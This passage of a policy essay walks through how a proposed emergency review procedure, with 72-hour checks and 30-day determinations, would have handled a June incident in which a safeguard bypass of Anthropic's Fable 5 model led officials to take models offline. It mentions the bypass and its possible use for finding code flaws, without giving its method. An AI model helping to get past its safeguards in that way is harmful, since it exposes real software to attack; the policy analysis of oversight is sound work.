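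Rasser's plan covers much of this. A review agency would have 72 hours to check a serious claim and impose a temporary measure, and 30 days to issue a written determination. If it missed the deadline, the order would lapse. Rasser answers the objection that nobody can test a frontier model in three days by saying that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results from its pre-release tests. Three days seems realistic for a simple jailbreak but may not be for one that takes hours of agentic work to reproduce, and Rasser puts CAISI's staff at only about 30.

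### June under this procedure

Suppose that these rules had been in force in June, with Rasser's 72 hours for an emergency review.

| Date | What happened | What would have happened under the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy describes the finding to Bessent | Bessent refers Amazon to the lead office, which has the paper and a statement of Amazon's interests by 6 p.m. |
| Friday, June 12, morning | Officials and Anthropic argue by phone, though accounts differ | Anthropic gets a written notice and 24 hours to answer; CAISI reproduces the bypass |
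| Friday, June 12, evening | The letter arrives and both models go offline | Both models stay up, unless logs or intelligence show that a state is using the technique |
| Saturday, June 13 | Both models are offline | Anthropic sends its comparison with other models and a search of its logs; CAISI tests rival models |
| Sunday, June 14 | Security researchers publish their open letter | Officials issue a written decision by 6 p.m. |
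| June 15 to July 1 | The two sides negotiate without a published test | Anthropic works toward a stated test, and a judge reviews any restriction |

The decision on Sunday would have depended on whether the bypass let Fable 5 find serious flaws in real code that weaker models missed, and nobody has published a test of that. If the bypass didn't allow this, Fable 5 would have stayed available and Anthropic would have had an ordinary deadline for a fix. If it did, officials could have suspended only Fable 5's code repair. That suspension might have lasted about as long as the real shutdown, since Anthropic would still have needed time to train its classifier. Mythos 5's partners would have kept their access in either case, unless officials had evidence against a particular partner.

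Officials would have faced the hardest choice if a serious gain had appeared in several labs' models. They would have had to restrict OpenAI's model along with Anthropic's, or explain in writing why they were restricting neither. They would probably have looked for a milder measure than a shutdown.

Under this procedure, Fable 5 would have stayed online for about two days longer than it did, and if the bypass really was dangerous, a foreign service could have exploited it during that time. CAISI might also have needed more than a weekend for the harder test. Officials would then have had to choose a temporary measure on incomplete evidence, much as they did on June 12, but the measure would have had an expiry date and they would have had to justify it to a judge.
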